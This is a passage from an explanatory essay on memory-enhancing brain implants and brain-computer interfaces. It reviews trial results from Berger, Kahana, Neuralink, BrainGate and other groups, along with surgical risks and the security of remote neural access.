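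Comparing beliefs two at a time would not be enough either. Someone might believe that a shop closes on Sundays, that she bought her lamp there, and that she bought it on a Sunday. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three together are not. A person with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to check and about 167 quadrillion sets of three, so the device would indeed need to be "high-throughput". It would also have to read beliefs out of the brain, which nobody can do. And it would not detect a false memory that fitted everything else she believed, like the broken glass in the film of a car crash.

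### The hippocampal prosthesis

The best-known attempt to strengthen memory storage began with rats. Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues chemically damaged the connection that carries signals from CA3 to CA1, two neighbouring subregions of the hippocampus. They bridged it with a chip that recorded activity in CA3, predicted what should follow in CA1, and stimulated CA1 cells to match. According to the 2019 review *Memory Prosthesis*, rats with the chip succeeded in more than 90% of trials of a memory task, compared with fewer than 50% for rats with the damage but no chip.

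Hampson, Song and colleagues ran the first human trial, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). They recruited epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the brain to locate the source of their seizures. Eight patients received brain stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). Each looked at an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from a set of four or five. The researchers recorded neurons during this task and used the correct trials to model how each patient's CA1 cells fired in response to CA3. In a later session, they stimulated CA1 in the pattern the model predicted while the patient looked at the image to be remembered.

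Performance on the short-delay task was 37% better than baseline. In a further test, patients had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and performance improved by 35%. The device could not insert a chosen memory, although Hampson said the team could "write in" a patient's own code for memory. The model took no account of what was in the picture and only reproduced the kind of activity that had accompanied successful storage. Hampson described it as a boost to natural memory, not a replacement for it.

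The 2026 review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* points out that eight patients are too few to show how widely the result applies. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 25 patients and found smaller gains. Patients with no history of head injury recognised 81.1% of images after model-based stimulation and 70.6% without it, a relative gain of about 15%. Roeder and colleagues conclude that patients with a history of head injury benefited more, but their combined averages show relative gains of 14% to 16% in every group. The researchers also left out images of buildings because one version of the stimulation had consistently worsened memory for them.

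The team then tried something closer to writing particular content into memory. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 14 patients received a fixed pattern for each of five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. A patient looking at a picture of a dog might receive the pattern the model had derived from her own responses to animals. The team had enough data to test 67 combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine and worsened significantly in five.

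That is a weak result, and some of those results are probably chance, since 67 tests should produce a few false positives. Each patient saw only about seven matched pictures per category, so the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. Patterns from the wrong category also improved memory in seven combinations and worsened it in nine, which suggests that the patterns were less specific to a category than their labels indicate. The most encouraging result was that five of the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four patients with intact memory who received the same treatment.

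### Stimulation when memory is about to fail

Michael Kahana, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tried something simpler than imitating the brain's own firing patterns. They gave the brain a brief pulse of current whenever it seemed about to fail to store something.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, tested this on 25 epilepsy patients. The patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic to stop them rehearsing, and then tried to recall the words. Over at least three sessions without stimulation, the researchers trained software to predict from each patient's brain activity whether they would later remember the word on the screen. In later sessions, the system stimulated the brain for half a second whenever the predicted chance fell below 50%. The system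 is called closed-loop because the brain's current activity controls the stimulation.

The predictions were somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by 15% in relative terms. Stimulating other places had no reliable effect, and if anything recall got slightly worse. Patients in the first group had originally remembered about 26% of the words, so a 15% improvement would bring them to about 30%, or roughly half a word more per list if it applied to the whole list.

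A follow-up with 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (2023), found that the benefit depended on stimulating near white matter, which connects the brain's regions. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) analysed 50 patients. Closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 12.4% on average, although some patients got worse. Stimulation at random moments had no measurable effect.

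The preprint's results also weaken the case for using this as an enhancement. Patients who started with poor recall improved by about 22%, but those who started with better recall improved by only 3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same pattern did not appear in the patients who received random stimulation, although there were fewer of them. This suggests that the poor performers did not improve merely because they had a bad day at first. All of these patients had epilepsy, so the trials provide no direct evidence about healthy people.

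Kahana has since co-founded Nia Therapeutics to turn the method into a treatment. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the company's implant a Breakthrough Device Designation for memory loss after traumatic brain injury, according to Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but is not an approval. Nia Therapeutics has tested the implant, which records from 60 channels across four brain regions, in three sheep. The software detected from their brain activity whether they were moving or standing still, which is a reasonable check on the hardware but far from predicting what a person will forget. The company expects to start clinical trials in 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ابتكار واعد لعلاج فقدان الذاكرة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

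Surgery may not always be necessary. Riddle (2026), in *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation*, discusses a new meta-analysis of studies that used magnetic pulses through the scalp to reach regions connected to the hippocampus. The analysis suggests that the pulses improve memory for events. Vita-More left open whether her upgrades should be invasive, so magnetic stimulation would fit her plan as well as an implant would.

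### Better recall is not the same as true recall

In the word-list and picture experiments, the experimenters knew the right answers because they had chosen the words and pictures, but the implants had no access to those answers. The implants made patients more likely to store whatever they were shown, and would presumably have worked just as well on a list of false statements. They also acted while a memory was forming, so they could not correct one that was already wrong.

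A trial published in June 2026 came closer to the problem Vita-More describes, because it concerned memories that people already had. *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of five people with lasting damage from brain injuries. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, mainly to improve attention. The researchers showed each person 36 prompts and counted how often they could recall a specific event from their own life within 15 seconds.

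All five recalled more events during treatment than before it, with an average gain of 45.9%. Some starting scores were very low, so the largest relative gain was from 3.5 events to 7. The result only just reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test, which considers improvement alone, but five improvements is the strongest result that test can produce with five people. The study had no comparison group of similar patients without stimulation.

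Four months into treatment, one woman reported an "explosion" of detailed memories, particularly from a period before her injury that had been blank. At around one year, she also had a week or two of intense, film-like recollections, including the green carpet and the smell of incense at her grandfather's wake. These memories may well be accurate, and some relatives said that participants were recalling things they had previously lost. But the researchers counted a memory as a success if the participant pressed a button in time and then described a suitable event, without requiring evidence that it had happened. A memory's vividness does not show that it is accurate, but somebody could check the carpet against a photograph.

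How vividly or how much someone remembers is a poor guide to accuracy, even in people with extraordinary memories. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 people who can recall what they did on almost any date in their adult lives, and found them about as susceptible as ordinary people to false memories from misleading information and word lists. A stronger memory would therefore not remove the need for a record.

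### Why some forgetting is useful

Several psychologists and neuroscientists doubt that a memory with fewer errors is a better memory. Daniel Schacter, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people use pieces of remembered events to imagine future ones. Someone planning a difficult conversation might combine a colleague's face, an office she knows and an argument she once had with somebody else. The same flexibility means that people will sometimes combine the pieces wrongly when they are trying to remember. In support of this link between memory and imagination, Demis Hassabis and colleagues found in 2007 that four of five patients with damage to the hippocampus also had trouble imagining new scenes, such as a day on a beach.

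Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that forgetting helps people make decisions. It removes outdated information, such as a friend's old address. It also guards against overfitting, in which a model fits past cases so closely that it predicts new ones badly. For example, a child bitten by a brown dog beside a fountain should learn to be careful with strange dogs, but if she remembers every detail equally strongly, she may become wary of fountains too.

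The theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld adds a moral argument, in a lecture summarised by the Faraday Institute. She says that fallible memories help people to forgive, and that depression involves remembering too many unpleasant things. She also points out that people alter memories when they recall them, which can help them recover from trauma.

These arguments show that some forgetting is useful, but not that people forget the right amount or the right things. Nobody benefits from forgetting her children's names. Richards and Frankland's argument concerns a brain that has to use the same memories to keep a record and to generalise from it. But a statistician who fits a simple curve to her data can keep the data. A person could likewise let her natural memory fade and simplify as usual, and consult a separate record when the details mattered.

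This seems to me the right kind of reply, though it protects only the first of the three devices.

An implant that strengthened memory storage whenever it was weak would directly interfere with natural forgetting. Ezzyat and colleagues' system stimulated the brain on about half of all words, regardless of whether a word was worth remembering. Content-specific stimulation might eventually let people be more selective, and Roeder and colleagues suggest reserving it for especially valuable or urgent memories, such as a child's name or whether the stove is on.

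Even a separate record would have some effect on natural memory. Looking something up reactivates the memory and may change it, and people who rely on a record may store less themselves. A couple who could replay every quarrel might also find it harder to get over one. These are reasons to consult the record sparingly, which would be impossible with a device that replayed memories automatically.

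### Who decides which version is the error

In Hamming's code, an error is any difference between the current bits and the bits originally stored. A memory has no agreed original. A device could compare it with what happened, with what the person noticed at the time, or with what she remembered last year, and each comparison might identify a different error.

Suppose a man was terrified in a car crash and has gradually come to remember it more calmly, perhaps with a therapist's help. A device that treated his earliest memory as the correct version would treat his recovery as damage and restore the terror. A device that checked his memory against dashboard camera footage could correct the colour of the other car, but the footage would not show how frightened he ought to feel.

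The owner is the obvious person to decide whether her memory or the record is right, and she can easily do so if the device shows her the record without changing her memory. She might conclude that she was wrong, or that the camera missed what happened. A device that silently rewrote the memory would take that choice away, because she would remember only the corrected version. The owner, her doctor or the manufacturer would have to set the rules for corrections in advance, and an outsider who gained control of the device could change them.

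Dementia makes the owner's authority harder to rely on. A woman who keeps asking when her dead husband will be home falsely believes he is alive, and a contradiction detector would presumably flag that belief every time. Correcting her might mean that she learns of his death each afternoon as if for the first time, so her family might reasonably switch the detector off even though it works correctly.

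## Connecting a brain directly to a computer network

Both of Vita-More's 2006 plans include a "direct mind-linkup" with computing networks. Connecting to the network is now easy, because once a brain signal reaches a phone, the phone can send it anywhere on the internet. Paralysed people with implants already browse the web and play online games this way. Getting the signal across the first few millimetres, from the neurons to the electronics, is hard. Sending signals back into the brain is harder still, so people with these implants usually look at a screen to find out what the computer has done.

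### From a neuron to a cursor

When a neuron fires, it produces a spike, a voltage pulse of about a tenth of a volt that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode outside the cell usually picks up only about a ten-thousandth of a volt, and only from cells within about a tenth of a millimetre. Recording single neurons therefore requires putting electrodes into the brain.

Neuralink's coin-sized implant replaces a small disc of skull. According to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, it has 64 threads, each thinner than a hair and carrying 16 electrodes. The threads reach a few millimetres into the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. A robot inserts them, steering around blood vessels.

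The implant takes about 20,000 readings a second from each of its 1,024 electrodes and uses ten bits for each reading:

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 ≈ 205 million bits per second

The implant's wireless link can carry only about one million bits per second, so the chip has to discard more than 99% of the data. It filters out the slow voltage waves that many cells produce together, detects the sharp spikes, and sends a summary of them to a phone or computer by Bluetooth.

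A program called a decoder then works out which movement the person intended. Suppose it receives signals from just four neurons, each of which fires fastest when she tries to move her hand in one particular direction:

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second at rest | Spikes per second now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Left | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Up | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Down | 20 | 14 | −6 |

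Subtracting left from right gives 24, and subtracting down from up gives 12, so the cursor moves right twice as fast as it moves up.

Real decoders use hundreds of channels, and most neurons respond to a mixture of things, so nobody can fill in the table by hand. The software learns it during calibration. According to the investment firm Social Capital, a Neuralink user spends about 20 minutes imagining particular movements while the software learns which firing patterns go with them.

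Speech decoders work in much the same way, but they decode attempted movements of the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx. The software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model chooses the most likely words. This removes many errors, but it can also turn a badly decoded sentence into a fluent one that the speaker never intended.

### Why movements are easier to read than thoughts

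Movement is unusually easy to decode. The brain has to send its commands to the muscles in a usable form, and surgeons know roughly which parts of the motor cortex control the hand and the tongue. Researchers can ask a participant to try to bend her left thumb fifty times, so they know what each recording should contain. When she uses the decoder to move a cursor and it makes a mistake, she sees the cursor go the wrong way and adjusts.

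But a thought about whether to sell the house probably involves many brain regions at once, and she cannot have exactly the same thought fifty times on request. There is also no cursor to show whether the device decoded it correctly.

In 2025 a team led by Erin Kunz at Stanford decoded sentences that people with implants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Imagined speech produces a weaker version of the motor cortex activity seen in attempted speech, so this was still close to decoding a movement. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used a brain scanner to produce rough paraphrases of stories that people were listening to. Each person first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner, and a decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another. These experiments show that a device can recover some mental content besides movement, but the researchers already knew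 the words or stories involved.

### How to measure the speed of a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid. One square lights up, the user clicks it, another lights up, and so on. The standard formula for the bit rate is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of squares. Choosing one of many squares conveys more information than choosing one of two, and the logarithm measures how much more. The formula subtracts 1 from N because it comes from keyboards on which one key only deletes mistakes. It subtracts wrong selections because the user would have to spend a further selection undoing each one.

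A grid of 35 by 35 has 1,225 squares, so each net correct selection is worth log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. A user who makes 47 net correct selections a minute makes 0.783 a second:

10.26 × 0.783 ≈ 8.0 bits per second

Neuralink's definition is slightly different. *Play Webgrid*, a public version of the company's test, calculates the score from net correct selections per minute, grid size and the number of click types, but does not give the formula. If a user chooses among three kinds of click as well as 1,225 squares, she has 3,675 options, and each selection is worth about 11.84 bits, so she needs only about 41 net correct selections a minute to score 8.0. The worked example therefore agrees with Neuralink's definition if there is one click type, but two people with the same score may select at different speeds if they use different numbers of click types.

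Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of squares in the grid adds only one bit per selection, whereas doubling the user's speed doubles the score.

### Neuralink's results

Neuralink put its first implant in a person, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. The company had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, and more than 30 by November 2026. That month it said that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, and Neuralink has not given the size or length of the trial, according to Silverman's article *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

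| User | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Arbaugh, first research session, 2024 | 4.6 |
| Arbaugh, by May 2024 | 8.0 |
| Company record before October 2026 | 10.39 |
| Participant P15, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Average able-bodied person with a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Best score at Neuralink, presumably with a mouse | 17.1 |

The last figure comes from a fan site, ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, and the others come from Neuralink, directly or through press reports. Neuralink says 11.32 is better than most able-bodied people can do. That may be true, but it compares a participant who has practiced a great deal with people who mostly have not.

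Arbaugh's score fell sharply before it reached 8.0. In the weeks after his surgery, many threads slipped out of his brain. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working, according to Popular Science. A chart in Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows his daily best falling to about 2 bits per second. Neuralink then made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons and improved the decoder and the user interface, and his score rose above its earlier peak.

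For the second recipient, Neuralink reduced the movement of the brain during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. It saw no retraction at first, but Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that Musk estimated only about 400 of the man's electrodes were giving signals. Electrodes can evidently stay in place and still record nothing useful. Neuralink later said that signals had improved in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh.

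Cursor control needs surprisingly few electrodes. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second with about 150, so adding thousands more would not necessarily make him much faster at the same task.

The company's October 2026 results concern a more everyday problem, calibration. The signals drift from day to day as electrodes shift and the body changes, so participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, describes how Neuralink trained software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them without labels showing what the user was trying to do. The software finds recurring patterns in the noisy signals and converts them into a more stable form for a decoder to use. Some participants could cut calibration from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. In one experiment,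 a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration.

Neuralink also tried a "teleporting" cursor, which jumps to the square the user seems to be aiming for instead of moving across the screen. Łysoń sees this as a step away from imitating a hand and a mouse.

Neuralink hopes that future users will need hardly any calibration because the software will have learned from other people's brains. The evidence for this is mixed. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company moved a model from one participant to another, left 99% of it unchanged, and got better results than with the second person's usual decoder. But Łysoń reports that models trained on several people's pooled data have not yet improved live use. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Miller, Bouchard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 2,000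 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which helped with eight decoding tasks. Brains therefore seem to share something that a movement decoder can use. All the October figures come from Neuralink's own technical post, and no outside group has checked them.

Musk expected much faster progress. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he predicted 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a megabit in five years. Over the next two years or so, the record rose about 40%, from 8.0 to 11.32 bits per second. A megabit per second, which he suggested might be reached by August 2029, is about 88,000 times that record.

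### Typing and speaking

For someone who cannot talk, typing speed is a more useful measure than a grid score. In a study by BrainGate, a long-running academic collaboration, two paralysed people typed by attempting finger movements on an imagined keyboard. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences. The faster typist reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). If each character counts as a choice among 30 keys, that is about 9 bits per second, close to the best cursor scores. Neuralink reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute with a similar method based on imagined finger movements.

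Decoding speech is faster. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got 23.8% of the words wrong. The error rate has since fallen a long way. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used a speech implant for two years without researchers present and returned to full-time work. According to the blog Live in the Future, he spoke at about 56 words a minute, roughly a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

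Harrell's result is probably the best evidence that a brain implant can be a dependable everyday tool, although it comes from one man. The equipment is also getting smaller. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) describes a speech decoder that runs on a mobile device and got as few as 4.39% of words wrong. That test used existing recordings, so nobody has yet used the decoder to hold a conversation.

Meta is working on decoding typed text from brain activity without surgery. In 2025 its researchers recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of healthy volunteers as they typed, and used software called Brain2Qwerty to work out what they were typing. The software got about 32% of the characters wrong on average, and the scanner weighed about half a tonne and needed a shielded room. The system was less practical than a keyboard, but it avoided the risk of brain haemorrhage that comes with surgery.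 Meta presented further work in *From Brain Waves to Words* in June 2026.

### Synchron, Precision, Paradromics and the Chinese trials

Neuralink's rivals differ mostly in how close their electrodes are to the neurons. To avoid opening the skull, doctors implant Synchron's device, a metal mesh with 16 electrodes, by pushing it through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. Ten people had received it by 2025. In the American trial, none of the six patients died or suffered lasting disability because of the device during the first year. However, the wall of the vein blurs the signal, and Synchron's users make selections far more slowly than Neuralink's.

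Precision Neuroscience slides a thin film with 1,024 electrodes under the skull and onto the surface of the brain. The film records the combined activity of many cells without piercing the tissue. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for use for up to 30 days, which is long enough for surgeons to map a patient's brain but too short for a permanent link.

Paradromics uses stiffer electrodes that enter the cortex. The company claims more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and says this rate is 10 to 20 times higher than those in Neuralink's and BrainGate's trials. But its figures come from sheep. A conference poster lists averages of 201.9 bits per second for one animal and 230.1 for another. The researchers played the sheep coded tones, with five tones standing for each letter, and identified the tones from the animals' brain activity.

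This is a sensible test of how much information the electrodes can pick up, but the sheep did not have to decide anything, whereas a person would have to choose what to say. At 4.7 bits a letter, 200 bits per second would be more than 40 letters a second, faster than anyone can decide what to write. Paradromics first tested its device in a person in May 2025, for about 20 minutes during an epilepsy operation, and the FDA later allowed a small speech trial.

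Chinese teams have moved quickly towards ordinary medical use. NEO, from Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle, places eight electrodes outside the brain's protective membrane and helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects with a powered glove. China's regulator approved it for sale in 2026. Eight electrodes provide too little information for fast typing but enough to control the opening and closing of a hand. Another Chinese team put much finer, flexible electrodes into the cortex of a man who had lost all four limbs, and reported in 2025 that he could play chess and racing games.

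### From a computer to a sensation

A computer sends a signal into the brain by passing brief pulses of current through an electrode. The current makes nearby neurons fire, often hundreds or more at once, along with some farther away whose fibres pass close to the electrode. The person's experience depends on where the electrode is. In the area that handles touch, the pulses may feel like pressure on a finger. In the visual cortex, they usually produce a phosphene, a small spot of light.

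Touch has worked best. Nathan Copeland, who is paralysed from the chest down, controls a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor area of his brain. He also has electrodes in the touch area, and in 2021 a team at the University of Pittsburgh connected these to sensors in the robotic hand so that he could feel when it gripped something. With signals travelling both to and from his brain, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

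Implants that provide sight are much cruder. In a study published in 2021, a woman who had been blind for 16 years had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months and could recognise some letters made of phosphenes (perceived spots of light). Neuralink's planned visual implant, Blindsight, was still waiting for regulatory approval in January 2026. Musk said its resolution might be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

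The most successful devices stimulate a sense organ or its nerve. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses and deliver them to the nerve from the ear, usually through no more than 22 electrodes. Many users can follow speech after months of practice. Science Corporation, founded by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak, has a comparable device for the eye. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people with age-related blindness who completed a year with its retinal chip could read noticeably better than before.

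### Why nobody can write knowledge into a brain

A cochlear implant delivers a rough version of the sound of the word "bread", and the listener's brain works out the meaning, so the implant does not need to represent it. A device that gave someone the French word for bread without letting her hear or read it would instead have to find the cells and synapses that hold her idea of bread and link them to a new sound, a spelling and a grammatical gender, ideally without disturbing her English.

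Connecting a brain directly to a computer network would require knowing the neural code, which nobody does, as Horgan pointed out in his reply to Koch. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he describes several candidates for it. In a rate code, only the number of spikes matters, so 010101 and 100011, with three spikes each, mean the same thing. In a temporal code, the timing also matters, so the two sequences can mean different things. In a population code, the joint activity of many cells carries the meaning. The brain may well use all three in different places.

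The neurobiologist Steven Rose doubts that anyone could read a thought even with a perfect recording of the brain. Horgan recounts Rose's thought experiment, in which a "cerebroscope" records everything in Rose's brain as he watches a red bus. Rose says the machine could not reconstruct what he feels, because his reaction depends on his whole history, including nearly being run over by a bus as a child.

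Rose's argument does not hold for all decoding. Harrell's decoder produces his words without data on his life history, because he spent time training it on his own signals. This kind of calibration cannot be used to write new knowledge, because it records a pattern that a person can already produce, and someone who does not know the French for bread has no such pattern. Copying it from a French speaker would not help much either, since the two brains store words in different cells with different connections. The memory implants described earlier avoid the problem by strengthening patterns that arise in the patient's own brain.

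Links that fetch information could arrive much sooner. A user could silently ask a question, have software decode it, and hear the answer through an earphone. This might be very convenient, but the user would be consulting a reference work and would know French, for example, only while connected.

### Four routes to more channels

Current implants reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so most advocates of merging with machines expect new technology to reach far more of them.

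The most direct approach is to add electrodes. McGill's newsletter essay *2026 Annual Report* gives Neuralink's targets as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Even 25,000 would be one channel for every 3.4 million neurons. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from a thousand to a million takes ten doublings, or about seventy years at that pace. Companies with a lot of money may well beat that trend, but each extra electrode thread makes another cut in the brain, and more electronics produce more heat.

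Merge Labs wants to replace electrodes with molecules and exchange signals with them through ultrasound or similar means. One of its founders, the Caltech engineer Mikhail Shapiro, works with gas vesicles, air-filled protein shells that some microbes use to float and that reflect ultrasound well. If a virus or another carrier delivers the right genes, an animal's cells can make the shells and show up on an ultrasound scan. Shapiro's laboratory has also designed versions whose echo changes with the level of calcium, which rises inside a neuron when it fires. In principle, a scanner could then detect neurons firing without any wires in the tissue.

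A simpler ultrasound method already works in people. It detects changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are busy. In 2024, researchers used it to follow a man's brain activity while he played a video game and a guitar. Ultrasound passes poorly through bone, but this man had a plastic window in his skull because of an earlier injury. Blood flow also lags behind neural activity by a second or more, so a cursor controlled this way would respond slowly. The molecular version should be faster, but users would need gene therapy in the brain, which is hard to reverse. Without a window, the ultrasound would also have to pass through the skull. Merge Labs has not shown a working interface of this kind in a person.

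Science Corporation proposes to connect the brain to a computer through living neurons. Its engineers load an implant with lab-grown neurons and place it on the surface of the brain, where the neurons extend fibres into the tissue. The engineers use optogenetics to make these neurons fire in response to light. Each neuron can form thousands of synapses, so a modest number might reach a great many of the patient's own neurons. In a 2024 preprint, the company reported that five of nine mice with such implants learned to use the light signal to choose between left and right. The engineers cannot yet choose which cells the new neurons connect to, and they also have to keep the new neurons alive and protect them from the immune system.

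Kurzweil's plan to link the neocortex to the cloud with microscopic robots is the most ambitious. He expects the robots to arrive in the 2030s and to travel through the capillaries, the brain's smallest blood vessels. This route is reasonable because capillaries pass close to almost every neuron. But they are so narrow that red blood cells go through in single file, so a robot that stopped in one might block it.

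In 2019, Nuno Martins, Robert Freitas and colleagues published the most detailed version of this idea. They proposed one robot for each neuron and many more for the synapses, with a total data flow of about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. Power alone would be a severe problem. If each of 86 billion robots used a billionth of a watt, together they would release 86 watts inside a brain that normally runs on about 20. To keep the total to about one watt, each robot would have to sense, compute and transmit on about 12 trillionths of a watt.

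The nearest thing to Kurzweil's robots is a set of tiny light-powered devices that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached to immune cells and injected into mice in 2025. The cells carried the devices through the bloodstream to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons. This shows that electronics can reach the brain without surgery. A link to the cloud would also need devices that record and communicate individually, which these did not do.

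| Route | Furthest stage by late 2026 | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| More electrodes | People, with about 1,000 per implant | Tissue damage, heat, data |
| Ultrasound images of blood flow | People with a window in the skull | Slow signal, bone |
| Gas vesicles that respond to firing neurons | Laboratory and animal work | Gene delivery, bone |
| Implants with living neurons | Mice | Survival of the cells, uncontrolled wiring |
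| Communicating robots in the capillaries | Paper | Power, steering, communication, blocked vessels |

### Surgery, scars and fading signals

Any device implanted in the brain can cause bleeding, infection, seizures or a stroke. BrainGate has the longest safety record. Its 2023 review covered 14 people who had lived with implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. The review recorded 68 problems related to the device, six of them serious. There were no deaths from the device, no infections inside the skull and no implants removed for safety reasons. The most common problem was skin irritation around the connector that passes through the scalp. Fully implanted wireless devices avoid this because they have no such connector.

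Neuralink likewise reports no serious harm from its device. These are good results for experimental brain surgery. But if each patient had a 1% risk of a disabling haemorrhage, there would be about a 74% chance that nobody in a 30-person trial would have one.

Signals can fade even when the surgery goes well. The brain is soft and moves slightly with every heartbeat, so a stiff electrode rubs against it. Immune cells gather around the implant, and other cells form a scar that pushes neurons out of the electrode's short range. Flexible threads cause less rubbing, but Arbaugh's case shows that they can come loose. Fierce Biotech noted that Neuralink did not explain whether the body's reaction to the implant had contributed to this.

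Scarring does not always ruin a device. Some people have used the same implants for years, and Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* claims four years of stable recordings in animals. Someone who received an implant at 25 might want it to last 60 years, but she would more likely need several replacements, each requiring another operation. When Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace his implant, the medical team said it would rather avoid more brain surgery.

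### Approval for patients and use by healthy people

A regulator that approves an implant for people with ALS decides that its benefits outweigh its risks for them. Harrell's implant let him converse and work again, which can justify a considerable risk. A healthy person can already speak, and can reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. An implant would require surgery to open her skull, and if she practised until she matched P15's record, she would gain between one and three bits per second.

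An implant in the motor cortex might work less well for a healthy person than for a paralysed one. In a paralysed person, it picks up commands that no longer reach the hand. In a healthy person, the same neurons are busy moving the hand, so the decoder would have to distinguish commands meant for the cursor from those for holding a cup. Trials on paralysed patients cannot show how well this would work, or whether practising it would make a healthy person clumsier.

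Healthy people might get brain implants before any trial has tested the devices in people like them. Doctors in the United States may generally use an approved device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, so approval of an implant for ALS patients could allow a willing surgeon to put it in a healthy customer. That customer would be relying on safety data from patients who had much more to gain.

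## Remote access to the brain and how it could be secured

In *Strategic Sustainable Brain*, Vita-More proposes "remote neural access, guarded by security protocol." This could let a person use her brain to act on something far away, such as a robot in another city, or let someone far away access her brain. The second possibility can be useful, though it sounds sinister. Since 2021, doctors in the United States have been able to use the internet to adjust some patients' deep brain stimulators, which are implants that treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders with pulses of current.

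A connection that lets a person control a machine remotely can easily also let others stimulate her nervous system. Someone who operates a robot hand from a distance will want to feel what it is holding. To give her that feeling, a device must send current into her nervous system on instructions from the network, so anyone who controls those instructions also controls the current.

*The Handbook of Information Security for Advanced Neuroprosthetics* (Gladden, 2017) distinguishes the host of a neural device, who carries it, from its user, who operates it. They are often the same person, but Gladden also considers devices that the host and an outsider both operate, devices that only an outsider operates, and hosts who don't know they have a device.

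### A robot hand across the Atlantic

Kevin Warwick tried both kinds of access with the nerve implant he received in 2002. Surgeons in Oxford put an array of 100 electrodes in his left arm, in the median nerve, which carries signals between the hand and the brain. Wires ran under the skin to a connector outside his body. The trial lasted from 14 March to 18 June, according to *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003).

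In the best-known experiment, Warwick opened and closed his hand in a laboratory at Columbia University in New York. A computer detected the signals in his nerve and sent commands over the internet to Reading, England, where a robot hand copied the movement. Sensors in the robot's fingertips measured the force of its grip and sent the measurements back to New York. The implant turned them into pulses of current, which came faster as the grip tightened. Warwick (2020), in *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants*, writes that he could hold an object without squeezing too hard even when he looked away from the video link.

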